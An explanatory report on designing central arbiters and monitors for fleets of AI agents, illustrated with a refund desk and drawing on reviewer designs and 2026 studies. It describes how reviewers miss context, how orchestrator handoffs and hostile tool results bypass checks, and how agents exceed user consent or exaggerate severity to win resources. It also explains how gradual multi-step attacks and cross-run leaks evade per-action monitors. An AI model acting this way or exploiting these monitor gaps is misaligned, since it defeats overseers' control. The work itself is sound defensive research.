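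*More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) compared agents that kept raw records of past tasks with agents that kept lessons drawn from them. The agents with raw records succeeded more often in seven of nine combinations of model and benchmark. The paper also describes how a mistaken lesson could return after being deleted. The lesson leads the agent to act wrongly, the action goes into the records, and the agent later draws the same lesson from those records. The evidence for this loop is only a correlation between earlier and later lessons. If the loop does occur, deleting a bad ruling from the refund log would not be enough, because later rulings that relied on it would still be there. To find them, the desk would need to record which precedents each worker saw before it decided.

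## What does the arbiter fail to see in each worker's situation?

An arbiter usually has much less information about a case than the worker that sends it. It may not see the customer's exact request, what the worker found in files and databases, where a particular value came from, or what somebody has already approved. If one of those facts decides the case, the arbiter can apply the policy correctly to the information it has and still give the wrong ruling.

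The reviewers in coding agents read part of the worker's transcript at every check, but an arbiter for forty refund workers would start each question knowing only what the worker sent about the case. A memory of past rulings would not supply the missing facts, since the earlier cases had different ones.

### What two reviewers can read

Auto mode and Codex's Auto-review show their reviewers different parts of the transcript. A tool call is a command or other action the worker issues, and a tool result is what the call returns.

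| Material | Auto mode's reviewer | Codex's reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| User's messages | Yes | Yes |
| Worker's messages to the user | No | Yes |
| Worker's hidden reasoning | No | No |
| Tool calls | Yes, except read-only lookups | Relevant ones |
| Tool results | No | Relevant ones |
| Further checks | Claude Code supplies a few facts | Can make read-only checks, but rarely does |

Anthropic withholds the worker's messages because the worker might argue the reviewer into a bad decision, for example by writing that the user had implicitly approved an action. It withholds tool results because hostile instructions usually enter through them. The reviewer can often judge an action without seeing either. For example, sending a project's passwords to an unknown website is against the rules whatever the worker read beforehand.

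The reviewer cannot always tell where a value in a worker's command came from. In one of Anthropic's incidents, a user said "cancel my job", and the worker searched a computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Anthropic wants auto mode to block that, because the job might belong to somebody else. If the worker had instead checked the user's account and found exactly one job there, abc123, the reviewer could have seen the same message and the same delete command, so it would have had no good way to block one deletion and allow the other.

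Anthropic also varied how much of the transcript the reviewer saw. When the reviewer could read the worker's messages and the tool results, it did worse on the test of overeager actions. Anthropic added the two together, so either one could have caused the drop. Its explanation is that a shorter transcript is easier to read and leaves less room for the worker's framing. When the reviewer saw only tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for. Anthropic gives no figures for these comparisons.

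OpenAI made the opposite choice and lets its reviewer see tool results. Trębacz and colleagues want the reviewer to weigh the user's intent, the environment and the likely impact of an action, and tool results are often the only evidence about the environment. They also want it to block workers that follow instructions from untrusted content against the user's wishes, which is easier to recognise when the reviewer can see that content. That content might also mislead the reviewer. They report that more powerful models were better at working out what the user intended, but they don't compare reviewers with and without tool results.

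Some evidence from a setting other than coding agents supports giving a judge more information. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) had three models check whether claims matched a source document. Guessing would score 50%. The judges scored 57–59% without the source and 78–80% with it, so the weakest judge with the source beat the best one without it, even though their prices differed by a factor of at least ten.

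This conflicts with Anthropic's result less than it seems to, because the judges in that test received the document that the claims had to match, while auto mode's reviewer received a long transcript that included the worker's own account. Kumar and colleagues also found that extra material can make a judge less precise. When they placed a correct reference summary beside a news article, the judge lost 82% of the precision it had gained from seeing the article. An operator should probably give the arbiter the records that an action has to comply with and leave out the worker's arguments about them.

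### How a handoff hides the user

A worker that starts other workers, often called an orchestrator, creates a further gap. Each worker it starts is a subagent with its own context. Suppose no check takes place when the orchestrator hands over a task:

1. A user asks the orchestrator to find out why the team's nightly build is slow.
2. The orchestrator decides that old files are the cause. It starts a subagent with the instruction "Delete every cache older than a week on the shared build server."
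3. In the subagent's context, that instruction sits where a user's message would normally be.
4. The subagent issues the delete command. The reviewer looks for the user's permission and finds a message that names the exact action, so it allows the deletion.

The user never asked anybody to delete anything. The reviewer in step 4 followed its rules, but it mistook the orchestrator for the user.

Auto mode therefore reviews the task in step 2, when the reviewer can still see the user's words and tell that deleting the caches was the orchestrator's idea. A vaguer instruction such as "speed up the build" would probably pass this check. But if the subagent then chose to delete the caches, the later check on that command would find no message that mentioned deleting them.

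The check on the finished work covers a different risk, which is that a subagent with a legitimate task can read a hostile web page halfway through and start following an attacker's instructions. The reviewer's warning cannot undo what the subagent did, but it may stop the orchestrator from relying on a bad report. If the reviewer is unavailable, the report arrives with a note to verify the work first, according to Anthropic's documentation. In Claude Code, the reviewer now also checks messages that agents send to each other while they work.

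The same thing can happen without a hostile page or any bad intent. *MasDrift* (2026) describes a pattern in which the goal survives every handoff while the user's limits weaken and then disappear. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that developers generally don't train models to question the authority behind an instruction. The receiving agent therefore treats the request as approved.

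Login credentials don't solve this either. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a subagent whose credential identifies the software it runs on but not the user who asked for the work. The tool can confirm that the request is genuine, but not that anybody authorised it. One remedy is to limit the subagent's permission to a particular task, recipient or period. At the refund desk, a worker that passed a case to a payment worker could attach the customer's message and a permission to refund only that order.

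### When the reviewer misjudges consent

Auto mode missed 17% of overeager actions, mostly because it misjudged whether the user had consented. Anthropic describes two versions of this mistake. In one, the reviewer read a vague request too broadly. A user had said "Clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed set of code changes), and the reviewer treated this as permission to force-push, which the request did not mention. In the other, the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the reviewer treated that single approval as a standing one. An arbiter with a memory might make the second mistake more often, because it would have many more old approvals to draw on.

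Anthropic tried to correct these errors by rewording the reviewer's instructions, but every change made the reviewer worse overall. A stricter reading of consent would presumably have blocked more actions that users wanted.

The current documentation sets fairly strict rules for consent. Even an approval that names the exact action covers it only once, unless the user says it is a standing approval. A prohibition such as "wait until I review before deploying" stays in force until the user lifts it, even if the worker believes the review has happened. Anthropic doesn't report how much these rules reduced errors about consent.

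Models can do much better when the evidence of permission is explicit. The scenarios in *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) kept the requested action the same and varied only the evidence of permission. For example, a refund was allowed while a delegation was active and forbidden after somebody revoked it. Each scenario had two versions that should be approved and two that should be denied, so a reviewer that always or never allowed refunds would get half of them wrong.

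Of eight reviewers tested on 160 of these cases, two, Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS Safeguard, got every case right. Others did badly, and one general content-safety model allowed 72 of the 80 forbidden actions. So some fairly small models can judge permission when they have the policy, the request and a clear record of who granted what. Real users speak less precisely, so these scores would not carry over to requests like "Clean up the PR". But a refund desk could create a clear record by having managers approve refunds on a form that states the order, the amount and an expiry date.

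Adding a second reviewer is less promising. On a harder set of 1,215 requests, Qwen3.5-27B wrongly approved only one. When Jing and colleagues also required Safeguard's approval, the pair rejected that request, but also 171 legitimate ones that Qwen had approved.

### Facts that software can supply

When Anthropic launched auto mode, it warned that the reviewer might allow risky actions if the user's intent was ambiguous or if the reviewer didn't know enough about the environment (*Auto mode for Claude Code*). Later versions deal with the second problem partly by having software look up the facts.

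The command `git reset --hard` can discard changes that the developer has not yet committed. If there are no such changes, it may do no harm, but the reviewer can't tell from the command alone. Claude Code now runs `git status` itself before commands like this and shows the reviewer whether there is uncommitted work. The worker doesn't supply this information, so it can't misrepresent it.

The reviewer also needs to know whether a repository is public, because pushing confidential code to a public repository leaks it, while pushing it to the team's private one is routine. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that auto mode had begun to check whether the destination of a push was public, private or trusted. But if the worker looks up the visibility itself, the reviewer sees the command and not the answer. Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* explains that the reviewer assumes a repository is private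 unless something it can read, such as the user's own message, indicates otherwise.

An organisation's list of trusted services also gives the reviewer context. Anthropic says that repeated denials for the same destination usually mean the reviewer lacks this kind of context. Such a list works well for lasting facts about a company but not for facts about one case, such as why a parcel was late.

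The added context seems to have helped. Misses fell from 12% to 7% in Apollo Research's tests, and the main changes behind the drop were repository visibility, git status and rules about handling data. On attacks Anthropic had never had access to, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

Anthropic made the changes together, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the new facts and how much from the new rules. The attacks were also synthetic and deliberately hostile, so the improvement may not apply to a worker that misreads an instruction like "Clean up the PR".

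### A summary that leaves out the decisive fact

At the refund desk, suppose worker 31 handles another late kettle and sends the arbiter this summary:

> Customer wants a refund on day 19. The kettle arrived on day 16 because the courier we booked took it to the wrong depot.

Everything in worker 31's account is true, and an arbiter that counts courier delays as the shop's fault would approve. But the tracking record shows that on day 2 the customer used the courier's app to change the collection point and chose the wrong depot, so the courier took the kettle there. Worker 31 saw this entry and left it out because it seemed like a minor detail.

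No arbiter can correct this from the summary alone. If 100 cases fit the summary and the customer chose the wrong depot in 10 of them, the best an arbiter can do is approve all 100 and be wrong 10 times. A better model would make the same 10 mistakes. The rulings would also all agree with each other, so a consistency test would not reveal the problem.

Research on context compaction shows how easily summaries lose a user's instructions. Compaction replaces a long context with a summary so that the agent can keep working. In *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026), an agent cleaned up an email inbox after the user had told it to get approval before deleting anything. In 100 sessions, it never deleted an email without approval before compaction. After compaction, it did so in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had dropped the user's rule. When the user repeated the rule straight after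 compaction, the agent deleted emails without approval in only 13 sessions, so losing the rule explains much of the problem but probably not all of it.

Summaries seem especially likely to drop limits. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found that in real sessions between users and coding agents, compaction (summarizing the earlier session) dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone six times more often than descriptions of what to build. The agents' scores on ordinary tasks barely changed, so a company that measured only task success might not notice the loss.

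Copying a rule word for word seems to work better than summarising it. According to *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), summaries kept only 17% of users' constraints on average in one set of tests, while a separate step that extracted the constraints and pinned them in the context preserved most of them. Those summaries were for the agent's own use. A worker that summarises a case for an arbiter may do better because it is writing for a ruling, but it also has a task to finish and may select the facts that favour approval.

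Software can also lose facts before they reach a model. Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan (2026), in *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window*, studied an agent that diagnosed faults in computer systems. The program around the model cut tool results at a fixed length, which removed the end of about a third of them. In the shortened results, one list reached the model 99.3% of the time and another only 4.7% of the time.

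In a controlled test, the agent still found the fault when the results were cut, but it needed 28–43% more tool calls. Sehgal and colleagues concluded that lost data causes errors mainly when the agent has no other way to get the answer. Worker 31 could find the day 2 entry by opening the tracking record again, but an arbiter that receives only the summary has no other way to find it.

### Getting the fact to the arbiter

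One remedy is to replace the summary with a structured fact sheet. For worker 31's case, it might look like this:

| Field | Entry | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's request | "It came far too late. I want my money back." | Customer's message |
| Delivery date | Day 16 | Tracking record |
| Who booked the courier | The shop | Order record |
| Changes after dispatch | Day 2: customer changed the collection point | Tracking record |
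| Approvals | Checked, none found | Approval record |

The fourth row would lead the arbiter to the right ruling, but only if the owner had thought to include it. The desk would therefore need to add fields as new kinds of cases appeared. Software should fill in as many fields as possible, since a worker might leave one out or reword it.

The sheet should also distinguish "checked, none found" from a field that nobody filled in. In one set of runs that Sehgal and colleagues studied, 98 of 554 workers passed on no findings at all, and the next stage treated the missing findings as "nothing found". The sheet should record the limits of each approval as well. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports that 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model kept a claim but dropped the restrictions its source had placed on it. This led to unauthorised actions, which stopped when each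 memory was stored with a label recording its authority.

Designers could also require the arbiter to cite a row for each reason it gives. When Kumar and colleagues numbered the sentences of a source and required a citation for every complaint, false alarms fell from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer. But requiring more from the arbiter can cause new failures. Jing and colleagues asked reviewers to list the policy's requirements and the evidence along with their decision, and Qwen3.5-9B gave no usable decision in about three-quarters of cases. Software that forced the answer into a valid format fixed this.

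Claude Code has a small version of a fact sheet. An organisation can write a program that attaches a note to a tool call, for example to record that a query ran on a test database. According to Anthropic, the notes for one call can total at most 2,000 characters, and the reviewer normally treats them as unverified. The reviewer checks any claim of user approval against the user's own messages. Anthropic warns organisations not to copy tool output from untrusted sources into these notes, because any hostile text in it would then reach the reviewer.

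The arbiter could also ask the worker a question. Auto mode does something similar for risky deletions. Its reviewer blocks a command to delete a folder whose name is stored in a variable if it can't see what the variable contains. The worker can then repeat the command with the full path written out, which is a reliable answer because the path determines what the command deletes. Worker 31's answer would be less reliable, because the refund would go through even if it wrongly said that nobody had changed the delivery. It should send the relevant lines of the tracking record instead.

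The arbiter also has to notice when information is missing. "Took it to the wrong depot" gives it a reason to ask why, but a summary that said only "the courier was late" might not. In an example from Kumar and colleagues, an assistant said that the documents it had found did not give the cost of adding a second floor to a house. A judge that saw only this answer found nothing wrong with it in three runs. When the judge could also read the documents, it found the price range in the first document.

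An arbiter that doesn't notice it is missing information may also misdirect the worker. Kumar and colleagues had a model revise its answers using feedback from a judge that could not see the task's instructions. The share of instructions that the answers satisfied fell from 84% to 70%. When they told the model to revise without any feedback, the share rose to 87%.

The third remedy is to let the arbiter read the records itself, as Codex's reviewer can. This would work best in worker 31's case, because it doesn't depend on the worker noticing the entry or on the owner having planned a field for it. The arbiter doesn't need every record. In Kumar and colleagues' tests, a judge given only the most relevant 11% of a source found 98% as many errors as it did with the whole source, while placing the source among ten irrelevant documents lowered performance by 2 to 5 percentage points. But customers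 write some of the text in a refund desk's records, so an arbiter that reads them is exposed to the kind of manipulation that led Anthropic to withhold tool results.

Records can also mislead an arbiter that doesn't read the customer's messages. Suppose the customer had written, "I picked that depot because your email told me to." The tracking record would still show that the customer made the change, but the mistake would be the shop's.

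## What can a monitor over all workers see that a check on one cannot?

A monitor over all workers can catch violations that don't appear in any single action or case. Worker 31's arbiter ruled wrongly because it lacked a fact about the case. Even a check with every fact about its case would miss other violations, because they depend on how several actions add up or how two cases compare. When workers competed for the last of the goodwill budget, for example, each worker's credit was within the limit, but their sum was too large.

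### Actions that are harmless one at a time

*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gives the example of a policy that forbids a system from writing to the network after it has read a file. The policy permits either action alone, so a check that examines each action separately will approve both. To block the write, the check needs a record of the earlier read.

Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Local Allow, Global Deny*, call this kind of problem a compositional authorization failure. Every action passes its own check, but a whole run (everything an agent does on one task) or a pair of runs breaks the policy. In one experiment, they gave the model Qwen3-30B a calendar task with a limit on how much it could disclose in total. They ran the task 60 times under each of three conditions:

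| Guard | Runs that broke the limit |
|---|---|
| None | 22 of 60 |
| Compares each action with the user's purpose | 20 of 60 |
| Tracks total disclosure | 0 of 60 |

The purpose check made no measurable difference, because each disclosure fitted the purpose. The guard that tracked the total stopped every violation and blocked none of 120 harmless runs, which is unsurprising because it enforced the same limit that the agent was breaking. A second model, Gemma-4, never broke the limit even without a guard. The experiment is therefore better evidence that per-action checks miss excessive totals than of how often agents exceed the limit.

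A total for one run was enough in that test. If several refund workers each gave the same caller one detail about a customer, the guard would need a total across all the workers, as with the records that Zhang and colleagues split among agents.

Workers can also harm each other without exceeding their authority. In *Permitted but Unauthorized* (Kanchi, 2026), pairs of agents handled security incidents and competed for one escalation slot, which went to the more severe incident. Each agent was responsible for one incident but had technical permission to change both. A fixed program and a model judge each blocked every attempt to interfere with the other agent's incident, and the deadlines that agent needlessly missed fell from about 15 in 40 episodes to at most 1. But an agent could still take the slot by exaggerating its own incident's severity, which neither defence detected. A monitor over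 both agents could see which one lost the slot, but it would also need to know the winning incident's true severity to tell exaggeration from a real emergency.

### A leak that takes two runs to see

Suppose a user asks a scheduling assistant to find a time for a team meeting and lets it share when the user is free or busy. The times the assistant offers may depend on which slots are free, but must not depend on why the others are busy.

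In Pandey and colleagues' example, two versions of a week have the same free slots, including 10 and 11. The assistant offers slot 10 when a certain busy slot holds an ordinary meeting, and slot 11 when it holds a confidential interview. Either offer is fine by itself, but if the assistant always behaves this way, a colleague who knows its habits could learn about the interview from an offer of slot 11.

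The rule against writing to the network after reading a file is a property of one run. An operator can check each run separately, and the system obeys the rule if every run does. The scheduling rule is a property of pairs of runs, because it takes two runs together to break it. For any two runs *r* and *s*:

If *L*(*r*) = *L*(*s*) and *D*(*r*) = *D*(*s*), then *A*(*r*) = *A*(*s*).

Here *L* is the task and its stated purpose, *D* is the information that the purpose allows the assistant to use (which slots are free), and *A* is the part of the offer that matters to the policy, such as the slot and any reason given. If two runs have the same task and the same free slots, the assistant must make the same offer in both.

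Pandey and colleagues prove that a monitor that sees one run at a time and never raises a false alarm will catch no violation of this rule:

1. Take any run *r*, and imagine an assistant that only ever produces *r*. The only pair to compare is *r* with itself.
2. The offer in *r* is the same as itself, so this assistant obeys the rule.
3. Flagging *r* would be a false alarm against this assistant, so a monitor that never raises false alarms must let *r* through.
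4. The same is true of every run, so the monitor flags nothing, including both runs of a leaking pair.

For example, an assistant that always prefers slot 11 leaks nothing, but its run in the week of the interview looks exactly like the leaking assistant's. The proof holds however the monitor makes its decisions, so a more capable monitor would not help.

A monitor could stop the leak by blocking every offer made after the assistant reads why slots are busy, but it would then block honest assistants too. Another solution is to generate the offer from a copy of the calendar that shows only which slots are free or busy. The assistant then can't leak why a slot is busy, but it also can't use that information when it would help the user.

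Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, works out how well a monitor can do with one run if some mistakes are acceptable. The measure is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of violations that the monitor catches and the share of clean runs that it lets through, so guessing scores 50%. The highest possible score is:

½ + ½ TV

TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities of any set of runs under a clean system and a leaking one. Suppose that in a given week a clean assistant offers slot 11 half the time, a leaking one offers it 70% of the time, and both otherwise offer slot 10. TV is then 0.2, and no monitor that sees one run can score above 60%. If both assistants offer slot 11 equally often, no such monitor can beat guessing.

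### Showing the same judges both runs

Pandey and colleagues showed the leaking pair to nine models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They wrote ten versions of the scheduling scenario and tested each model three times on each version, for 30 trials per model.

| What the model saw | Trials in which it objected, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Leaking pair, one action at a time | 0 for eight models, 3 for Kimi-K2.6 |
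| Harmless pair, one action at a time | 0 for seven models, 2 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 1 for Kimi-K2.6 |
| An obvious attempt to forward data to an outsider | 30 for all nine |
| Both runs of the leaking pair together | 30 for eight models, 17 for Llama-4-Maverick |

All the models stopped the obvious leak every time, so they were not simply lenient. Kimi's three objections to the leaking pair are probably ordinary caution, because it also objected to a harmless pair. Approving the separate actions was reasonable given what the models could see. The experiment illustrates the proof rather than a weakness peculiar to these models.

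Pandey and colleagues do not report how often the models objected to a harmless pair when they saw both runs, so some of the perfect scores could reflect a habit of objecting to pairs. Xu's experiments do count false alarms. In those, an assistant gave a customer a piece of personal information, and the monitor had to decide whether it belonged to somebody else. A monitor could rerun the request with the other customer's data changed and see whether the answer changed too. These are the average scores for mostly older models:

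| What the monitor had | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| One run | 50.5% |
| One run, with instructions to imagine the second and compare | 50.4% |
| Two real runs | 65.8% |
| Two real runs, with an explicit rule for comparing them | 90.0% |

Showing an arbiter a similar case therefore works better than telling it to imagine how it would have ruled on one. The monitor also needs instructions on what to compare. In a related experiment that Xu cites, attackers spread harmful code over several pull requests. Monitors that only read more of the history remained easy to evade, but adding one that tracked suspicious links between changes cut the evasion rate for gradual attacks from 93% to 47%.

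Pandey and colleagues surveyed six guardrails and found that none compares one run with another, though they only read the designs and did not test the software. Auto mode and Codex's Auto-review, which the survey did not cover, also judge each action from a single session.

Some defences against prompt injection compare runs, but these are versions of one worker's step rather than the cases of different workers. MELON, described in *MetaPI* (2026), repeats each step with the user's task hidden. If the agent still proposes much the same action, the instruction for that action probably came from something it read. *AgentSentry* (2026) replays a step up to four ways, with the user's request shown or hidden and the outside content original or cleaned, without carrying out the actions. Such comparisons can happen before an action takes effect.

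### What a comparison can prove

Comparing two runs gives a definite answer only if the assistant is predictable. An assistant that picks between free slots at random may offer slot 10 in one run and slot 11 in the next without leaking anything. Pandey and colleagues prove that no finite number of runs can show for certain whether a random agent's offers depend on the forbidden reason, though more runs do strengthen the evidence.

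Xu shows that the number of runs needed grows with 1/ε², where ε is the size of the difference to detect. If the interview changes the chance of offering slot 11 by 10 percentage points, a monitor needs some multiple of 100 runs of each kind. It needs 100 times as many if the change is 1 point.

The choice of what to compare also matters. Pandey and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 80 scheduling runs and at first found an apparent leak. But the raw outputs offered the same slots in both conditions, and their program had counted a word that happened to appear in different phrasing. They concluded that the model had not leaked, though the result is consistent with a true leak rate of up to 3.7%.

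Xu found that monitors that compared only the requested piece of information caught 99.7% of leaks in that piece but 1.4% of leaks elsewhere in the response. Monitors that compared the whole response caught 90.4% of the leaks elsewhere, but also flagged 75.7% of clean responses.

Pandey and colleagues studied separate runs of a single agent on synthetic tasks. They did not test forty agents working at once or measure how often such leaks happen in real work.

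### Like cases and like rulings

Their definition also seems to fit the refund desk, though this is my inference, because they do not discuss whether different workers' rulings agree. Let *L* be the rules in force, *D* the facts that the rules allow to matter, and *A* the ruling. Under the formula, two cases with the same relevant facts must then get the same ruling under the same rules, which is a property of pairs of cases.

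Someone who reads only worker 7's case, or only worker 23's, cannot tell whether the desk treats like cases alike, because that requires comparing at least two rulings. Approval records from an arbiter that starts afresh for every question, or from the reviewers in coding agents, can likewise show consistency only if somebody compares the cases. Cursor made one such comparison by testing a single case repeatedly.

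The monitor needs to compare workers' decisions only where the rules allow two defensible answers. If the owner added the sentence about courier delays to the rules, worker 23's denial would break them, and a check on that case alone could catch it.

Randomness is less of an obstacle here than for the scheduling assistant. If two cases really are alike and get opposite rulings, that one pair is enough to prove the desk has been inconsistent, even if chance was the cause. Finding out why is harder, because a single pair could be a coincidence. If the owner suspects that workers refuse rude customers more often than polite ones with the same claims, the desk would need many cases to test that.

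*FairMon* (2026) is better suited to such patterns because it checks fairness requirements over a stream of decisions. Its developers connected it to the European Union's public database of content moderation decisions by large platforms.

### Where the records have to meet

The records of workers 7 and 23 have to be combined, but that doesn't require an arbiter. *Centralized vs Decentralized Monitors for Hyperproperties* (Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues, 2024) compares one monitor that sees every run with separate monitors that each watch one run and exchange messages. It proves that both designs reach correct verdicts for a large class of rules. The separate monitors avoid a single point of failure, but they have to communicate.

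The comparison can also happen after the workers have finished. *Monitoring Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) gives methods for runs that arrive together and for runs that arrive one after another. An auditor that reads the refund desk's decision log receives the runs one after another.

Gupta, Henzinger and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness*, built a monitor that could do much of this work. It stores every past decision and, for each new one, finds all the earlier cases that were similar but had a different outcome, so that a person can examine them. They ran versions of it on 10.5 million decisions, far more than a refund desk is likely to make.

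The monitor needs a way to measure how similar two cases are, and this is the hard part for refunds. If the log omits a decisive fact, such as who chose the depot, the refund auditor will report a conflict where there is none, or accept matching rulings that should have differed. It should compare the fields used to decide fault and ignore differences in wording.

Gupta and colleagues also point out that a log without conflicts does not prove that the decision-maker is consistent, because the cases it would have decided inconsistently may never have come up. Such a log is stronger evidence of consistency when the cases are close calls. If workers approve a type of claim 60% of the time, ten such claims will produce at least one conflict more than 99% of the time. If they approve it 98% of the time, ten claims will produce a conflict only about 18% of the time. An auditor will therefore find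 the most contested questions quickly if they come up more than a few times.

Anthropic monitors Claude's computer use after the fact to look for misuse. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues) gives the example of a request to click a button, which could be a software test or part of a scheme to defraud advertisers. A model summarises each interaction, then summarises hundreds of those summaries together and cites examples for a person to check. Staff judged 96% of the first-stage summaries accurate enough to assess harm. The system usually groups interactions by user, so a refund desk that copied it would need to group cases by policy question to compare the two kettle cases.

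An auditor with the full log can compare rulings as well as a live arbiter with a memory can, and better than one without. But the arbiter can see worker 7's refund before it rules on worker 23's case, while the auditor may find the conflict only after both customers have had their answers. The auditor also can't tell from the conflict alone which ruling was wrong, so the owner has to decide. If the refund was right, the shop can still pay the customer it turned away, but if the refund was wrong, the shop may not get its money back.

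## How much delay and cost does a central ruling add?

A live arbiter can stop a worker before it gives a customer the wrong answer, but the worker has to wait for the ruling. In published tests, a model usually takes between half a second and ten seconds to check an action. A queue can make the delay several times longer. The operator also pays for the tokens that the arbiter reads and writes, and for the work that a worker repeats after a false block. In the published tests, a check often cost well under a cent.

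### One ruling

Timings vary with the model, the hardware and the length of the answer. *StepGuard* (2026) and *Safety Sentry* (2026) timed models that check each step an agent takes. *Parallax* (2026) and *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (2026) also timed fixed rules, and Gosmar and Dahl did so on a laptop.

| Source | Fixed rules | Model |
|---|---|---|
| *StepGuard* | no figure | 0.6 s |
| *Safety Sentry* | no figure | 1.6 s |
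| *Parallax* | under 1 ms | 2.1 s |
| Gosmar and Dahl | under 1 ms | 5.6 s or 9.5 s, depending on the model |
| *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* | under 1 ms | 15.3 s |

The model times are averages, and some rulings take much longer. In the last of these tests, the slowest took nearly three minutes.

Besanson (2026), in *SARC*, argues that a check should never need another model call, because the call doubles the time per step and is as unpredictable as the behaviour it is meant to limit. The objection about time seems too strong, since *Safety Sentry* added 42% to the time of each step and *StepGuard* accounted for only 7% of total task time. Unpredictability is a more serious objection, because separate calls do give conflicting rulings on borderline cases. But the checks Besanson prefers, on things like amounts and identities, can't settle questions such as whether a courier's delay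 was the shop's fault.

### The queue at the refund desk

Suppose the desk has one arbiter that takes 2 seconds per ruling on average, and each of its forty workers asks a question every 100 seconds. Questions arrive at a rate of λ = 0.4 per second, and the arbiter can answer μ = 0.5 per second. If questions arrive at random and ruling times vary in the way that simple queueing models assume, the mean time from question to ruling is:

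*W* = 1/(μ − λ)

With forty workers, that is 1/0.1 = 10 seconds, of which 8 are spent in the queue.

| Workers | Share of time the arbiter is busy | Mean time to a ruling |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40% | 3.3 s |
| 40 | 80% | 10 s |
| 45 | 90% | 20 s |
| 49 | 98% | 100 s |
| 50 | 100% | keeps growing |

The arbiter uses its spare capacity to clear a burst of questions. Increasing the number of workers from 40 to 45 halves that spare capacity, so the delay doubles.

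These figures are approximate. If every ruling took exactly 2 seconds, the mean delay would be 6 seconds with 40 workers and 11 with 45. The formula also assumes that questions arrive at the same rate however long the queue is, which is reasonable if workers take up other cases while they wait. If each worker instead stops until it gets its ruling, then works for 100 seconds before asking again, fewer questions arrive when the queue is long. The mean delay is then 6.6 seconds with 40 workers and 11.7 with 50, though the desk handles fewer cases.

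Faster rulings reduce delay more than one might expect. If each ruling took 0.6 seconds, 40 workers would wait only 0.8 seconds on average, but at 3.3 seconds per ruling, the arbiter couldn't keep up with more than 30 workers.

Besanson applies a more general version of the formula to people who review difficult cases. Suppose a manager takes ten minutes per case. If the arbiter refers one question in 500 to a manager, the mean time to a decision is about 19 minutes, but if it refers one in 250, the mean rises to more than four hours. The owner therefore has to consider how many managers to have when deciding which cases need one.

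### Parallel copies

A second copy of the arbiter, drawing on the same queue, would cut the mean time to get a ruling for forty workers from 10 seconds to about 2.4. But if the arbiter is supposed to remember its rulings, the copies need a way to share them. Even with a shared log, if workers 7 and 23 ask about their kettles in the same few seconds, two copies may give opposite rulings before either ruling is logged. Workers that decide for themselves face the same race condition.

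The desk could instead send all courier questions to one copy and everything else to the other. If the questions split evenly, the mean is 3.3 seconds. But something has to sort the questions first, and a week with many courier problems would overload one copy while the other sat idle.

The reviewers in coding agents mostly avoid this problem. Their calls don't share rulings, so a company can run many at once without making them less consistent. Delays measured on those products are therefore poor evidence of how much delay a single arbiter with a memory of its past rulings would add.

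### Tokens and money

A short verdict takes little time to generate but is less useful. *Safety Sentry* writes about 78 tokens per check, covering the decision, a reason and, where needed, a question for the user. In the same test, the small safety model Llama Guard 3 wrote 3 tokens in 0.15 seconds but gave no reason, so anyone reviewing a flagged case would have to examine it from the beginning.

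Checks that also repair something take longer and use more tokens. *ExpGuard* (2026) protects agents from corrupted records of past tasks, a risk for any central arbiter that keeps a decision log. It added 9.7 seconds and about 1,600 tokens per task. An alternative in which a model audited and rewrote the records added 24.3 seconds and about 4,100 tokens.

The text a reviewer reads can cost more than the text it writes, because the reviewer rereads part of the transcript at every check. If every action added 500 tokens to that part, the reviewer would read about 2.5 million tokens over 100 checks and about 10 million over 200. Servers can reduce this cost by reusing earlier processing of the same text. An arbiter that kept every refund case in its context, at 200 tokens per case, would have 288,000 tokens of history after an hour.

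Single checks can still be cheap. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (2026) reports 1.43 million calls for about $944, or roughly $0.0007 each. At that price, the refund desk's 34,560 questions a day would cost about $23. Larger models or longer case files would raise the cost.

### How many actions need a ruling

Most of a coding agent's actions never reach a reviewer. Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions in Codex, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to a reviewer, which denied 7. At 2 seconds per review, the 720 would take 24 minutes, while all 10,000 would take more than five and a half hours. The proportions depend on the work and on how an organisation sets up its sandbox.

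Auto mode's review also saves time by running in two stages. Of every 1,000 harmless actions that reach the reviewer, the first stage wrongly flags about 85. Only those need the slower reasoning stage, which clears all but 4 of them.

A single review can also cover several actions. According to Anthropic, when a sandboxed command in Claude Code needs to connect to several websites, the reviewer approves the list of sites along with the command, and the software checks each connection against that list. In an optional setting called Code Mode, the reviewer checks a block of code once before it runs and does not separately check the tool calls inside it.

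An automated reviewer saves time compared with asking a person. Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex stops for human approval about 200 times less often with Auto-review than with manual approval. Vorwerck (2026) reports in *Running auto mode in production*, published by Anthropic, that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default. For refund workers who would otherwise decide for themselves, the whole wait for a ruling is added delay.

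### How false blocks add up

At auto mode's false-block rate of 0.4%, a run with 500 reviewed actions has two false blocks on average. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.996⁵⁰⁰, or about 87%. With 100 reviewed actions, the chance is 33%. The first stage alone would produce about 42 false blocks in the 500-action run.

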